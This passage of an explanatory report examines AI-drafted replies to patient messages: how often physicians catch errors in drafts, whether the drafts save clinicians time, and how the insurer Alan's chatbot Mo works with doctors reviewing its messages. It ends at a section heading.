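Diabetic ketoacidosis is a complication of diabetes in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic. It can cause vomiting and stomach pain, like a stomach virus, but without hospital treatment it can kill within days.

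Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) divides the errors into objective inaccuracies and potentially harmful omissions. A physician who knows the drug or the current vaccine guidance can find an inaccuracy by reading the draft closely. Omissions are harder to see, as in the reply about the child, which gave generic information on stomach viruses that might all have been true. To find the error, the physician had to reread the parent's message and ask what else could explain the symptoms.

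The researchers counted an error as corrected only if the physician removed it before the message went out. Other edits, such as shortening the reply about the stomach bug or adding a kind sentence, did not count. This standard fits the catch rate, but it can't distinguish physicians who never noticed an error from those who noticed it and corrected it badly.

Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to adequately address each error. Only five flagged the child's ketoacidosis, and only one physician corrected all four drafts. Seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited, so at least four others must have edited it but left the error in.

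In a survey afterwards, 95% of the physicians called the drafts helpful, 90% trustworthy, 75% safe to use and 70% accurate. Only one physician had corrected every error, so at least 14 of the 15 who considered the drafts safe had sent a patient a reply that contained an error.

Biro and colleagues suggest several explanations, including automation bias, overwork and a tendency to stop looking for other diagnoses after seeing a plausible one. They also suspect that the 14 sound drafts made the physicians less vigilant. They did not test these explanations against each other in the simulation.

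### From a catch rate to messages sent

Suppose a clinic uses 1,000 AI drafts, and 50 of them contain a serious error. The 50 is an assumption to make the arithmetic concrete, not a finding. If physicians read every draft and catch 30% of the errors, slightly less than in the simulation, they correct 15 and send 35:

1,000 × 0.05 × (1 − 1 × 0.30) = 35.

That is about one faulty message in every 29. The result changes little across the range of catch rates that Biro and colleagues found. If doctors caught 25% of errors, as they did with the ketoacidosis draft, 37 or 38 would go out. If they caught 35%, 32 or 33 would.

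The clinic could get down to 10 if physicians caught 80% of the errors, or if the software made about 14 errors in 1,000 drafts instead of 50. Improving the software seems easier, but the benefit depends partly on the reviewers. If physicians grew so used to good drafts that they caught only 10% of the remaining errors, about 13 of the 14 would reach patients. The clinic would still be much better off than before, but almost entirely because of the software.

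### How drafts changed oncologists' replies

*The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study from Danielle Bitterman's group in Boston, had already given reason to worry. The study used GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to invent 100 cancer patients, each with a question about symptoms. An oncologist corrected the cases to make them realistic, and GPT-4 drafted a reply to each. Six radiation oncologists first answered the questions themselves and later edited the drafts. Each handled 26 cases, which gave 156 ratings of the drafts.

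The oncologists judged the draft safe in 82.1% of ratings and fit to send without editing in 58.3%, according to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that ran the study. In 11 ratings (7.1%) they saw a risk of severe harm if the draft went out unedited, and in one (0.6%) a risk of death. Most of the harmful drafts misjudged how urgent the problem was, as did Biro's blood clot and ketoacidosis drafts.

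The drafts also changed what the doctors told patients. Replies the doctors wrote unaided averaged 34 words, GPT-4's drafts averaged 169, and the edited drafts averaged 160. The edited replies were much closer in content to the drafts than to what the same doctors had written unaided. GPT-4's drafts contained more education and self-care advice than the doctors' own replies but were less likely to recommend that the patient come in, whether urgently or not.

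Oncologists also agreed with each other more when they edited AI drafts. Chen, Guevara and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete. The average rose from 0.10 for unaided replies to 0.52 for edited drafts. More consistent advice may be good for patients, but it may also mean that the doctors had adopted GPT-4's assessment in place of their own. The researchers therefore asked whether such a tool supports doctors' decisions or makes decisions for them.

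The study doesn't show how often doctors catch errors, because the oncologists rated the harm of the drafts and not of the edited replies. Its figure of 7.1% is also not a reliable error rate for current software, because GPT-4 is an old model and the ratings came from six people judging invented cases.

### Trials with deliberately flawed advice

A randomised trial can measure the effect of bad advice more directly, by giving sound suggestions to one group of doctors and flawed ones to another. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports such a trial, which ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. Its 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on LLMs, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions and ordinary references. For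 half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the suggestions for three cases. Three other physicians graded the answers without knowing who had received which advice.

| | Sound advice in all six cases | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

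The second group's averages include three cases with sound advice. If those physicians did as well as the other group on the sound cases, they chose the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with flawed advice (2 × 76.1 − 90.5 = 61.7).

Even so, they seem to have resisted the bad advice more often than Biro's physicians corrected bad drafts. The tasks were different, since a physician asked for a diagnosis has to think about it, while one editing a reassuring reply may think mainly about the wording. The physicians in the Pakistani trial could also ignore ChatGPT, and only about 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

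The trial had no group working without AI, so some of the gap may come from correct suggestions helping the first group, and not only from wrong ones hurting the second.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which bad advice had a far larger effect. In it, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists graded correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their share still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

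One randomised trial in real clinics found no such effect. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors who saw patients with and without help from a chatbot called PreA. A program did little better than chance at telling the two sets of notes apart, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. They call this compelling evidence that doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's assessments. The result is reassuring but less conclusive than that, because if the chatbot was usually right, a doctor who copied it would have written much the same note as one who did not. Only cases in which the chatbot was wrong could show the difference, and the researchers planted no errors.

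### Objections to Biro's simulation

Twenty physicians are too few to estimate the catch rate precisely. If 7 of 20 correct an error, the 95% confidence interval for the share of similar doctors who would correct it runs from about 15% to 59%. The study also tested only four errors, and others, such as a tenfold overdose or another patient's name, might have been much easier to spot. The 30% figure is therefore a rough estimate. The finding that physicians miss many serious errors when reviewing drafts is better supported, because the results were similar for all four errors and the other experiments are consistent with it.

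The setting was also artificial. Real doctors might catch more errors, because carelessness could harm someone and they may know the patient. They might also catch fewer, because they answer messages between appointments, while people in a study know that someone will look at their work. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested the effect of time pressure on medical experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images. The experts abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong AI suggestion in about 7% of 560 assessments, with or without time pressure, but their errors were larger when they were rushed. The 7% is not comparable with Biro's figures because it is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right.

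Doctors in real clinics can also discard a draft and write their own reply. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in pilots used few of the drafts, edited nearly all of those they used, and did not consistently save time. An error in a discarded draft harms nobody, so counting every faulty draft overstates the danger.

In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) ran an automated error check on 1,570 real drafts from Stanford's clinics. It found an average of 0.27 errors per draft in the 132 that clinicians had used and 0.69 in the rest. The clinicians were evidently rejecting many bad drafts, and were best at avoiding obvious faults, such as an incomplete answer, the wrong name or details from another patient's record.

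A few subtler errors, including failure to send the patient for urgent care, were slightly more common in the drafts clinicians used. The differences were about one percentage point or less, which in 132 drafts could come from one or two cases. The pattern still agrees with Biro's results, in which most physicians missed a possible blood clot and a child's ketoacidosis. The Stanford figures describe the drafts before editing, so some of the errors may never have reached a patient.

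Another objection is that 4 faulty drafts in 18, or 22%, is more than doctors would see in practice. The Stanford check flagged at least one error in 307 of its 1,570 drafts, or 20%, but many of these were minor, such as a message that was too short or lacked empathy. Serious errors are probably much rarer. That would mean fewer dangerous messages, but doctors would be no better at catching them. Biro and colleagues warn that complacency grows as software becomes more reliable, so doctors who rarely see a bad draft might catch a smaller share of them.

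### Would doctors do better without a draft?

The physicians in Biro's simulation never wrote replies from scratch, so it cannot show whether the drafts made the replies less safe. The answer depends on the kind of error. A physician writing without a draft is unlikely to repeat old vaccine guidance that they know has changed, but might well still mistake the child's ketoacidosis for a stomach bug.

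In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye surgeons in India answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery in three ways: by writing the reply themselves, by editing an LLM's draft, and by telling the LLM what to change. Each question got one answer of each kind, and other surgeons rated the answers without knowing which method had produced them. They marked unaided answers as harmful 14 times, edited drafts 7 times and drafts revised by instruction 5 times. Both kinds of AI-assisted answer also scored higher for accuracy and completeness.

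The unaided answers were about 90 characters long, compared with 335 for the edited drafts, and some failed because they were so short. In one, the doctor told a patient that complete bed rest was not recommended and that they could resume daily activities, but mentioned no precautions. A surgeon in a clinic would probably add these in conversation.

The surgeons edited only 34 of the 144 drafts (23.6%) when they could change the text directly. They corrected some real mistakes, including a claim in one draft that no needle goes into the eye and an instruction in another to fast for six hours when two would do. But they let smaller disagreements pass. One surgeon would have advised waiting two weeks before hair washing, but he kept the draft's advice to wait one week because it was "not completely wrong".

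A doctor can therefore miss many of the errors in AI drafts and still send better replies than they would write alone, if the drafts are good enough. As in the nutritionists' test of AI diet plans, nobody rated the unedited drafts, so it is unclear whether the surgeons' changes made them safer.

### What carries over to coaching

Most coaching messages describe something less dangerous than the child's ketoacidosis, but a drafted reply can leave out the same kind of warning. The constantly thirsty man with prediabetes might get a draft that praises his rapid weight loss. A coach who checks the draft for mistakes will find none, but may realise that the man needs a blood test if they read his message first.

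A lay coach has less training than Biro's physicians to recognise such a case, and a dietitian may be no better at spotting a blood clot. Coaches who know a client well may still notice when something changes. No study described here planted errors in coaching drafts, so the 30% in the calculation should not be taken as a coach's catch rate. It does show that a professional licence doesn't guarantee a high catch rate.

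### Showing sources and explanations

One way to help reviewers is to show them the sources for the software's answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 exam-style questions alone, then saw an LLM's answer with its sources and could change their own answer. They also judged whether each source supported the LLM's answer. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

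Sources helped when the LLM was right and seemed to do harm when it was wrong:

| | Physician thought a source supported the LLM | Physician thought no source did |
|---|---|---|
| LLM right, physician wrong at first: switched to the LLM's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| LLM wrong, physician right at first: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The bottom row contains only 48 decisions. Chanda and colleagues also did not assign convincing and unconvincing sources at random, so a physician who already found a wrong answer persuasive may have been more likely to find its sources convincing. Still, sources did not protect these physicians from well-supported mistakes. Biro's ketoacidosis draft could have cited an excellent page about stomach viruses, but the reviewer would still have needed to ask whether the child had a stomach virus, and a citation does not prompt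 that question.

Explaining the software's reasoning to clinicians has not helped much either. In a trial by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians were 61.7% accurate with advice from systematically biased AI and 63.9% accurate when the advice came with explanations, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. The improvement was not statistically significant.

The point at which doctors see the AI's output may matter more. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it before forming their own view. A messaging system could prompt the doctor to record how urgent the problem is before showing the draft. This would take time and only partly solve the problem. In Chanda's study, physicians always answered first, yet they gave up a correct answer in 17 of the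 48 cases in which the LLM was wrong.

### Flagging errors automatically

Software can also point out where a draft may be wrong. *CARE* (2026) tests a system that flags unsupported sentences in AI summaries of medical documents, along with important sentences missing from the summary. With its help, the share of true omissions found during review rose from 50.4% to 79.0%, but this counts an omission as found if the software flagged it, even if the clinician did nothing. Clinicians using the system removed or rewrote only 56% of the unsupported sentences. The test included just three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper.

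The Stanford check does something similar for replies to patients. An LLM reads the patient's message, the draft reply and up to five similar past messages with the clinicians' replies. It flags any error in the draft and classifies it as one of 59 kinds. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues compared its results on 100 drafts with a physician's. The LLM found 64% of the broad types of error that the physician had marked, and about 40% of its flags were false alarms. The past replies helped most with identifying the exact error, raising the share found from 29% to 58%. The check often missed violations of a clinic's own procedures, which staff may never have written down.

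The Stanford researchers did not test whether doctors who see the flags correct more errors. In the example of 1,000 drafts, suppose the check flags 32 of the 50 serious errors. If doctors fix all 32 and catch 30% of the other 18, about 13 errors go out, compared with 35 without the check. If false alarms have taught them to dismiss flags and they fix only half of the 32, about 29 go out. If they also assume unflagged drafts are safe and catch none of the other 18, the total rises to 34, almost as many as without the check.

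## Do AI-drafted replies save clinicians time?

Hospitals introduced AI drafts largely because clinicians could not keep up with patient messages. Olsen (2026) reports in *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds* that these messages rose 153% between 2020 and 2025, while office visits also increased. Drafts have often made replying feel easier, but most studies that timed the work found that they saved little or no time.

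### How drafts reach the inbox

*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found 23 studies of AI drafts, seven of them in working clinics. All seven tested GPT-4 inside Epic, a widely used electronic health record. When a patient's message arrives, the software writes a draft and shows it with the message. The clinician can press "Start with Draft" and edit the text, or press "Start Blank Reply" and ignore the draft.

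Health record software keeps an audit log of what each user does and when. Researchers can use the log to measure several things:

- reading time, before the clinician starts a reply, which includes any time spent on the draft
- writing time, which includes editing
- turnaround time, or how long it takes for a reply to go out
- the share of drafts that clinicians use

Faster turnaround doesn't necessarily mean that clinicians spend less time on replies. If a doctor answers a message at noon instead of five o'clock, the patient waits five hours less, but the doctor may have worked just as long. The time clinicians spend reading drafts they don't use is also hard to measure, because logs can't show whether a clinician read a draft before starting a blank reply.

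### The 2024 pilots

Most of the early evidence comes from pilots that hospitals published in 2024. Hu and colleagues describe five that reported how often clinicians used the drafts, how long the work took or what clinicians thought of them.

| Pilot | Drafts used | Measured time | Clinicians' views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia and colleagues, 162 clinicians | 20% | No change in reading, writing or replying | Lower workload and exhaustion scores |
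| Tai-Seale and colleagues, 122 physicians, including controls | Not given | Longer reading, no change in replying | Mixed |
| English and colleagues, 119 staff | 12% | Not measured | Over 90% of nurses thought drafts improved efficiency |
| Afshar and colleagues, 27 physicians, later 44 staff | 17.5%, later 35.8% | Not measured | Fewer "thumbs down" after a change of prompt |
| Yan and colleagues, 69 clinicians | Not given | Not measured | 72% thought drafts could reduce mental load, 41% inbox time |

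Only two of these pilots timed the work, and neither found that the drafts saved time. Tai-Seale and colleagues had the stronger design, because they gave some physicians the drafts before others and compared both groups with physicians who had no drafts. Physicians with drafts spent longer reading and sent longer replies.

The drafts' length probably contributed to this. Every study in the review that compared lengths found AI replies considerably longer than human ones. Clinicians also rarely sent a draft unchanged. In the pilot by Afshar and colleagues, they used only 2.6% of drafts with minimal or no editing.

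These pilots are out of date as a test of the technology because GPT-4 is an old model. They still show that clinicians can like a tool and believe it saves time even when the logs record no saving.

### What the New York logs recorded

*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal et al., 2025) analysed audit logs from October 2023 to August 2024 for 75 health professionals at a large New York health system. The logs covered more than 55,000 patient messages, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*.

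The professionals used 19.4% of the drafts. Use rose from 12% to 20% as the health system refined the prompt, the standing instructions that tell the model how to write. The increase was largest among physicians, who preferred short, neutral drafts. Support staff liked warmer ones, so one style was unlikely to suit everybody.

The median response took 331 seconds with a draft and 355 seconds without one. This 24-second (6.76%) difference is the study's main evidence that drafts save time, although replies that used drafts took slightly more steps in the inbox.

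The drafts may not have caused the difference. Professionals chose when to use them, and may have done so for simple questions they would have answered quickly anyway. Those who started from scratch may also have read the draft first and rejected it, which would have added to the time they spent replying. The study therefore doesn't show how long the same messages would have taken in an inbox without drafts.

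The software also drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that got no reply. A patient may have written only to say thank you, or a nurse may have phoned instead. The 19.4% figure presumably refers only to answered messages, because 19.4% of all messages would mean that almost every reply began as a draft. If so, only about 4 drafts in 100 became part of a reply.

Mandal and colleagues estimated that reviewing a draft adds 135.42% to the time it takes to read the patient's message, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. If a message takes 20 seconds to read, reviewing the draft takes about 27 more.

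### When a draft pays for itself

A draft saves time only when a clinician uses it, but it can cost time whenever a clinician reads it. The balance for each message is

net saving = share of drafts used × minutes saved per used draft − minutes spent reading each draft.

Suppose that clinicians use 20% of drafts, that each used draft saves 2 minutes of writing, and that reading each draft takes half a minute. The 20% is close to what the pilots and the New York study found, but the minutes are assumptions. The result is

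0.20 × 2 − 0.5 = −0.1 minutes.

The clinic loses 6 seconds per message, or 10 minutes for every 100 messages. To break even, clinicians would have to use 25% of the drafts.

| Invented example | Share used | Minutes saved per used draft | Minutes reading each draft | Net saving per message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 2 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| More drafts used | 40% | 2 | 0.5 | +0.3 |
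| More drafts used, but each needs more editing | 40% | 1 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Shorter drafts | 20% | 2 | 0.25 | +0.15 |

Clinicians may use AI drafts often without saving time overall. In a Dutch hospital study, *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (2025), clinicians started from the draft 58% of the time. Those who kept a reasonable amount of its text wrote their replies faster, but clinicians also spent longer reading before they began to write, and total inbox time was about the same.

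By the New York figures, reading unused drafts could easily take up all the time that the used ones save. For every 1,000 messages answered, 194 replies would start from a draft and save 24 seconds each, or about 78 minutes in total. If the professionals spent six seconds on each of the other 806 drafts, they would lose that saving. About 4,000 more messages would have drafts but go unanswered, and if those drafts are counted too, one second per unused draft would be enough to cancel the saving.

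The easiest way for clinicians to save more time is to read the drafts less closely, but their reading is also the safety check. In Biro's simulation, physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, so a clinic that saved time by skimming could send patients more errors.

Drafts seem more likely to save time in coaching. Jimison's coaches took 35% less time with them, and because they had to write to every simulated patient, no draft was for a message that needed no reply. A weekly coaching message to the man with prediabetes is similar, but an inbox where he can ask anything, or just say thanks, is closer to the New York case.

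AI scribes, which draft doctors' notes after appointments, have a similar advantage because a visit normally needs a note. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* (2026), a review of AI in hospital paperwork, describes a randomised trial in which scribes cut the time spent on notes by about 22 minutes for every 8 hours with patients.

### How much would a clinician edit?

How much time a clinician saves by using a draft depends on how much of it they have to change. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) estimated the amount of editing at Dartmouth, in New Hampshire, by comparing texts, without timing anyone.

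The researchers collected 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their clinicians at a rural health system. They used 144,000 of them to train models, and the tests covered 700 messages. The health system had not introduced AI drafts, so no clinician edited these drafts for a real patient.

For each test message, the researchers had a clinician's reply and an LLM's draft. They estimated the editing in four steps:

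1. They split the clinician's reply into sentences.
2. A second LLM, acting as a judge, looked for matching content in the draft.
3. Sentences with no match counted as text the clinician would have to add, and unmatched text in the draft counted as text to delete.
4. They combined the two into a score from 0 to 1.

The score, called edit-F1, uses two proportions. *Recall* (*R*) is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contains, and *precision* (*P*) is the share of the draft that the clinician would keep:

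edit-F1 = 2 × *P* × *R* / (*P* + *R*).

Suppose a doctor's reply to the man with prediabetes has four sentences and the draft has eight, two of which match sentences in the reply. Recall is 2 in 4 and precision is 2 in 8, so the score is 2 × 0.25 × 0.5 / 0.75 ≈ 0.33. Seegmiller and colleagues would interpret this score as a third less editing than starting without a draft.

The judge agreed with human experts 96% of the time about which content matched, so the score is a reasonable measure of overlap. It is not a reasonable measure of time, because it counts an addition and a deletion equally. A doctor can delete a paragraph in a second but may need a minute to think of the right question to add.

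### What the drafts left out

Those missing questions were the models' clearest weakness. The table shows the share of replies with each kind of content, averaged over three small models that a hospital could run on its own computers.

| Content | Clinicians | Models without adaptation | Models trained on the clinicians' themes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about symptoms | 36% | 2% | 29% |
| Question about medication | 30% | 5% | 20% |
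| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% | 28% |
| Plan for tests or treatment | 19% | 82% | 31% |

Without adaptation, the models usually offered an assessment and a plan when a clinician would often have asked for more information. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux and felt constantly nauseous. The AI draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet because of the drug, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

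When an AI-drafted reply misses the point, a doctor can replace it with one short sentence. Realising that it has missed the point takes longer than the edit, and comparing the draft with the final reply cannot measure that time.

### How much did adaptation help?

The researchers tried several ways of making drafts more like clinicians' replies. The simplest was to give the model instructions describing eight themes of a good reply, such as empathy, questions about symptoms and what to do if things get worse. The most elaborate was to train the small models on pairs of better and worse drafts based on the same themes.

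The two best systems scored 0.25 and 0.26, which the researchers interpret as a 25% to 26% reduction in editing. The 26% is relative to having no draft, so Dartmouth's press release overstates the effect of adaptation when it says that adapting AI to individual physicians can reduce editing by 26%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which achieved that score, had already scored 0.23 without adaptation. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did slightly worse with the themes (0.22) than without them (0.25).

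Training helped the small models more, raising their average from 0.16 to 0.20 on the same set of messages. The researchers also adapted the models to clinicians in general, and they recommend adapting them to individual clinicians next.

This could matter a great deal because clinicians' replies differ so much. Some clinicians like to tell patients what to do if symptoms get worse, while others think this burdens patients. When the researchers treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another, it scored only 0.24. The best AI drafts were therefore about as close to a clinician's reply as a colleague's reply was.

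The score may also overstate how much clinicians would edit in practice. It assumes they would change a draft until it matched what they would have written unaided, which the Boston oncologists did not do.

Tim Burdick, a family doctor and one of the Dartmouth researchers, guesses that drafts will not bring a substantial benefit until doctors edit less than 30% of the content. He says that a doctor who has to edit 75% may be better off starting again. By the study's measure, even the best drafts needed close to that much editing. Burdick also says that better drafts could save a busy clinician an hour or two a day, but the team has not yet measured how long editing takes.

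### Is less mental effort worth having?

Drafts may help clinicians even when they don't save time, because starting from a rough reply may be less tiring than writing each one from scratch. In the pilot by Garcia and colleagues at Stanford, scores for workload and work exhaustion improved even though reading and writing times did not. The Dutch researchers suggest that reduced mental effort may explain why their clinicians kept using drafts that saved no time overall.

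This is a reasonable defence, since burnout is a problem in its own right. Clinicians also seem to distinguish the two benefits. In the pilot by Yan and colleagues, far more expected drafts to reduce mental load than to reduce time in the inbox.

The evidence for relief is weaker than it looks, though. The Stanford pilot lasted five weeks, surveyed 73 of its 162 clinicians and had no comparison group. Enthusiasm for a new tool or a quieter month could have improved the scores. A longer trial that gave drafts to only some clinicians could test whether the relief lasts.

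Part of the effort of answering a message goes into deciding what is wrong with the patient, and a draft that removes this effort may also remove the chance to notice an error. Ideally, drafts would save clinicians from typing and adding polite phrases but leave the medical judgement to them. The workload scores do not distinguish the effort of writing from the effort of making that judgement.

A hospital should therefore decide whether it is paying for less exhausted clinicians or for the capacity to answer more messages with the same staff. Lower exhaustion scores do not show that the same staff can answer more messages.

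### Have newer deployments saved time?

The largest recent evaluation had mixed results. *AI Portal Replies Do Not Always Save Time* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the study, which covered 983,154 first replies by 1,542 clinicians at Columbia University Irving Medical Center in New York from March 2023 to May 2025. The hospital introduced Epic's AI drafts in December 2024.

After the introduction of AI-drafted replies, turnaround time was 8.6% longer overall but 29.5% shorter when clinicians used a draft. Yesil emphasises the delays, while Overton's *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times* (2026), which appears to describe the same study, leads with the faster replies.

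Neither figure shows what effect the drafts had. Turnaround could have lengthened because clinicians received more messages or had fewer colleagues. The faster replies could reflect the kinds of messages clinicians chose to answer with drafts, as in the earlier New York study.

The drafts did not reliably change the overall share of replies that clinicians sent after hours. For questions about test results that arrived during the day, using a draft was associated with a 3.67 percentage point fall in after-hours replies. For messages that arrived outside working hours, it was associated with a 4.52-point rise. Yesil suggests that a ready-made draft makes it easier to answer from home. These results changed when the researchers defined working hours differently.

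Some hospitals report clearer savings but give less detail about how they measured them. In 2024, Becker's Hospital Review repeated a claim from Epic, which sells the software, that drafts saved nurses at Mayo Clinic about 30 seconds per message and could save 1,500 hours a month. *InBasket Utilization for Primary and Subspecialty Providers with Generative AI Implementation*, a conference poster from the University of California, Irvine, reports that clinicians spent less time answering messages, but calls its data preliminary.

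AI drafts may save support staff more time than clinicians. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* cites a pilot in which staff used 38% of drafts and responded 13 seconds faster on average. Support staff saved 23 seconds, while clinicians saved 3. According to TechTarget, the New York researchers saw drafts help support staff handle more messages that would otherwise have gone to clinicians. A doctor could save more time by not receiving a message than by answering it a few seconds faster. This would be safe only if support staff recognised the messages that still needed a doctor.

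### Better models and fewer drafts

Better models should increase both the share of drafts that clinicians use and the time each draft saves. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians judged that drafts from two systems run by their own hospital needed less editing than Epic's. The researchers tested only 51 messages and did not time the editing.

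*Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications* compared 157 replies from a specially built AI inbox assistant with 157 from a care team. Clinicians rated more of the AI replies than the care team's as needing major editing or as ones they would not use.

Even an excellent model cannot save time on a message that needs no reply. Mandal and colleagues therefore propose selective drafting, in which the software writes drafts only for messages where they are likely to help. In the invented example above, drafting every reply cost 10 minutes per 100 messages. Suppose the software instead drafts replies to only 30 of the 100, and clinicians use half of those drafts. With the same assumed minutes, the saving is

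30 × (0.50 × 2 − 0.5) = 15 minutes.

If the software wrongly withholds a draft, the clinician writes the reply as before. Choosing which messages to draft replies for is harder. Short administrative questions look promising, but the software may lack the information to answer them. *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Poursoltan and colleagues of how long different edits take. Edits to clinical interpretation took longest per message, but scheduling edits took the most time in total because they were so frequent. Giving the software an accurate appointment calendar might therefore save more time than improving its medical knowledge.

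Seegmiller and colleagues suggest replacing drafted text with a short prompt for subjects that clinicians disagree on. A note such as "ask about pregnancy?" takes a second or two to read, and the doctor still has to decide whether the question makes sense.

Software can also help without drafting replies. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* describes a system that sorted incoming messages and sent them to the right staff. In actual use, it reduced response times and the number of staff interactions.

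## Mo: a medical chatbot whose every message a doctor reviews

Mo is a chatbot that the French health insurer Alan added to its medical chat in 2024. It replied within seconds and a doctor checked each message afterwards, so patients did not have to wait for a clinician to approve a draft. Alan tested this arrangement with patients in the autumn of 2024. By March 2026, its health professionals were reading only the replies that software flagged and a small sample of the rest.

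Mo answered one-off medical questions and did not coach people towards a goal. Its review procedure could also work in coaching, but its safety figures don't apply there directly.

### The service and the software

Alan covered about 700,000 people in October 2024, mostly through an app. Members had been able to ask a doctor questions in the app since 2020. In the first nine months of 2024, they had more than 58,000 conversations with health professionals, about 62% of them with general practitioners (GPs).

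*Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024) describes Mo as several LLMs working in parallel, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI. The team compared models on more than 800 questions from the French exam that assigns medical graduates to specialties. They also cut off old conversations at points where a doctor would have replied, and had a physician judge what Mo wrote next. In another test, an LLM played patients, some with rare conditions or emergencies, to see whether Mo asked for the information it needed.

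Alan's employees used Mo first. A small share of members then used it, and specially trained GPs supervised their conversations. Alan then trained all the GPs on the chat before offering Mo to half of members.

### How the review worked

1. The patient describes a problem. Mo restates it and asks whether the patient wants to start with Mo or wait for a doctor.
2. If the patient chooses Mo, the chatbot asks questions and gives advice. Its messages have a different colour from a doctor's.
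3. A GP rates each of Mo's messages within 15 minutes by choosing one of four icons. The lowest rating hides the message from the patient.
4. A GP who hides a message has to take over the conversation. The GP can also stop Mo at any other time, and Mo never resumes.
5. When Mo has finished, the GP reads the whole conversation and rates its questions, advice, accuracy and overall quality.
6. The GP writes to the patient to confirm or add to the advice and answer any remaining questions.

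Patients can read Mo's advice before a doctor has checked it. In the experiment, the median reply to patients who were offered Mo came after 0.2 minutes, and patients took a median of 1.1 minutes to answer. Mo sent about four messages per conversation. At those speeds, four messages from Mo and three answers from the patient take about

4 × 0.2 + 3 × 1.1 = 4.1 minutes.

The exchange could therefore end more than ten minutes before the deadline for rating its first message. Lizée and colleagues report that doctors met the deadline but not how quickly they usually responded, so it is unclear how many patients read a message before a doctor did.

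If Mo recommends ibuprofen to a patient with a stomach ulcer, the patient may take it before a doctor hides the message. Google's AMIE avoids this risk by withholding its advice until a doctor approves it.

A correction also helps only if the patient sees it. In the experiment, 11% of patients offered Mo did not respond within 15 minutes, probably because they were not watching the chat. Someone who reads Mo's advice and closes the app could miss a correction too. In urgent cases, the GP can contact the patient directly.

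### The randomised experiment

The experiment ran from 30 September to 20 October 2024. Members started 1,566 conversations while Mo was active, and the software excluded 640 of them because they concerned insurance or administration or showed signs of mental distress, leaving 926. The researchers offered Mo to 474 randomly chosen patients, while the other 452 talked only to a doctor.

Of the 474 patients offered Mo, 340 chose it, 81 declined and 53 did not answer in time. *Is AI ready for patients?*, Alan's public summary of the study, reports that patients chose Mo in 81% of conversations, but this excludes those who did not answer. Including them, 72% chose Mo. Of the 340 who chose it, 298 completed their conversations.

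| Average patient rating | Offered Mo | Doctor only |
|---|---|---|
| Overall satisfaction (out of 5) | 4.58 | 4.42 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 3.73 | 3.62 |
| Trust (out of 4) | 3.63 | 3.65 |
| Empathy (out of 4) | 3.72 | 3.70 |

The differences in satisfaction and clarity were statistically significant but small. Only 17% of the patients offered Mo and 24% of the others gave ratings, or roughly 80 and 110 people. The researchers assigned patients to the groups at random, but patients chose whether to give a rating, so the people who gave ratings may have differed between the groups.

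Faster replies could explain some of the difference in satisfaction, since patients who talked only to a doctor waited a median of 4.8 minutes for each reply. Patients who used Mo also heard from a doctor at the end, so the experiment compared a doctor alone with a chatbot plus a doctor. It can't show how patients would rate Mo without a doctor.

### What the doctors found

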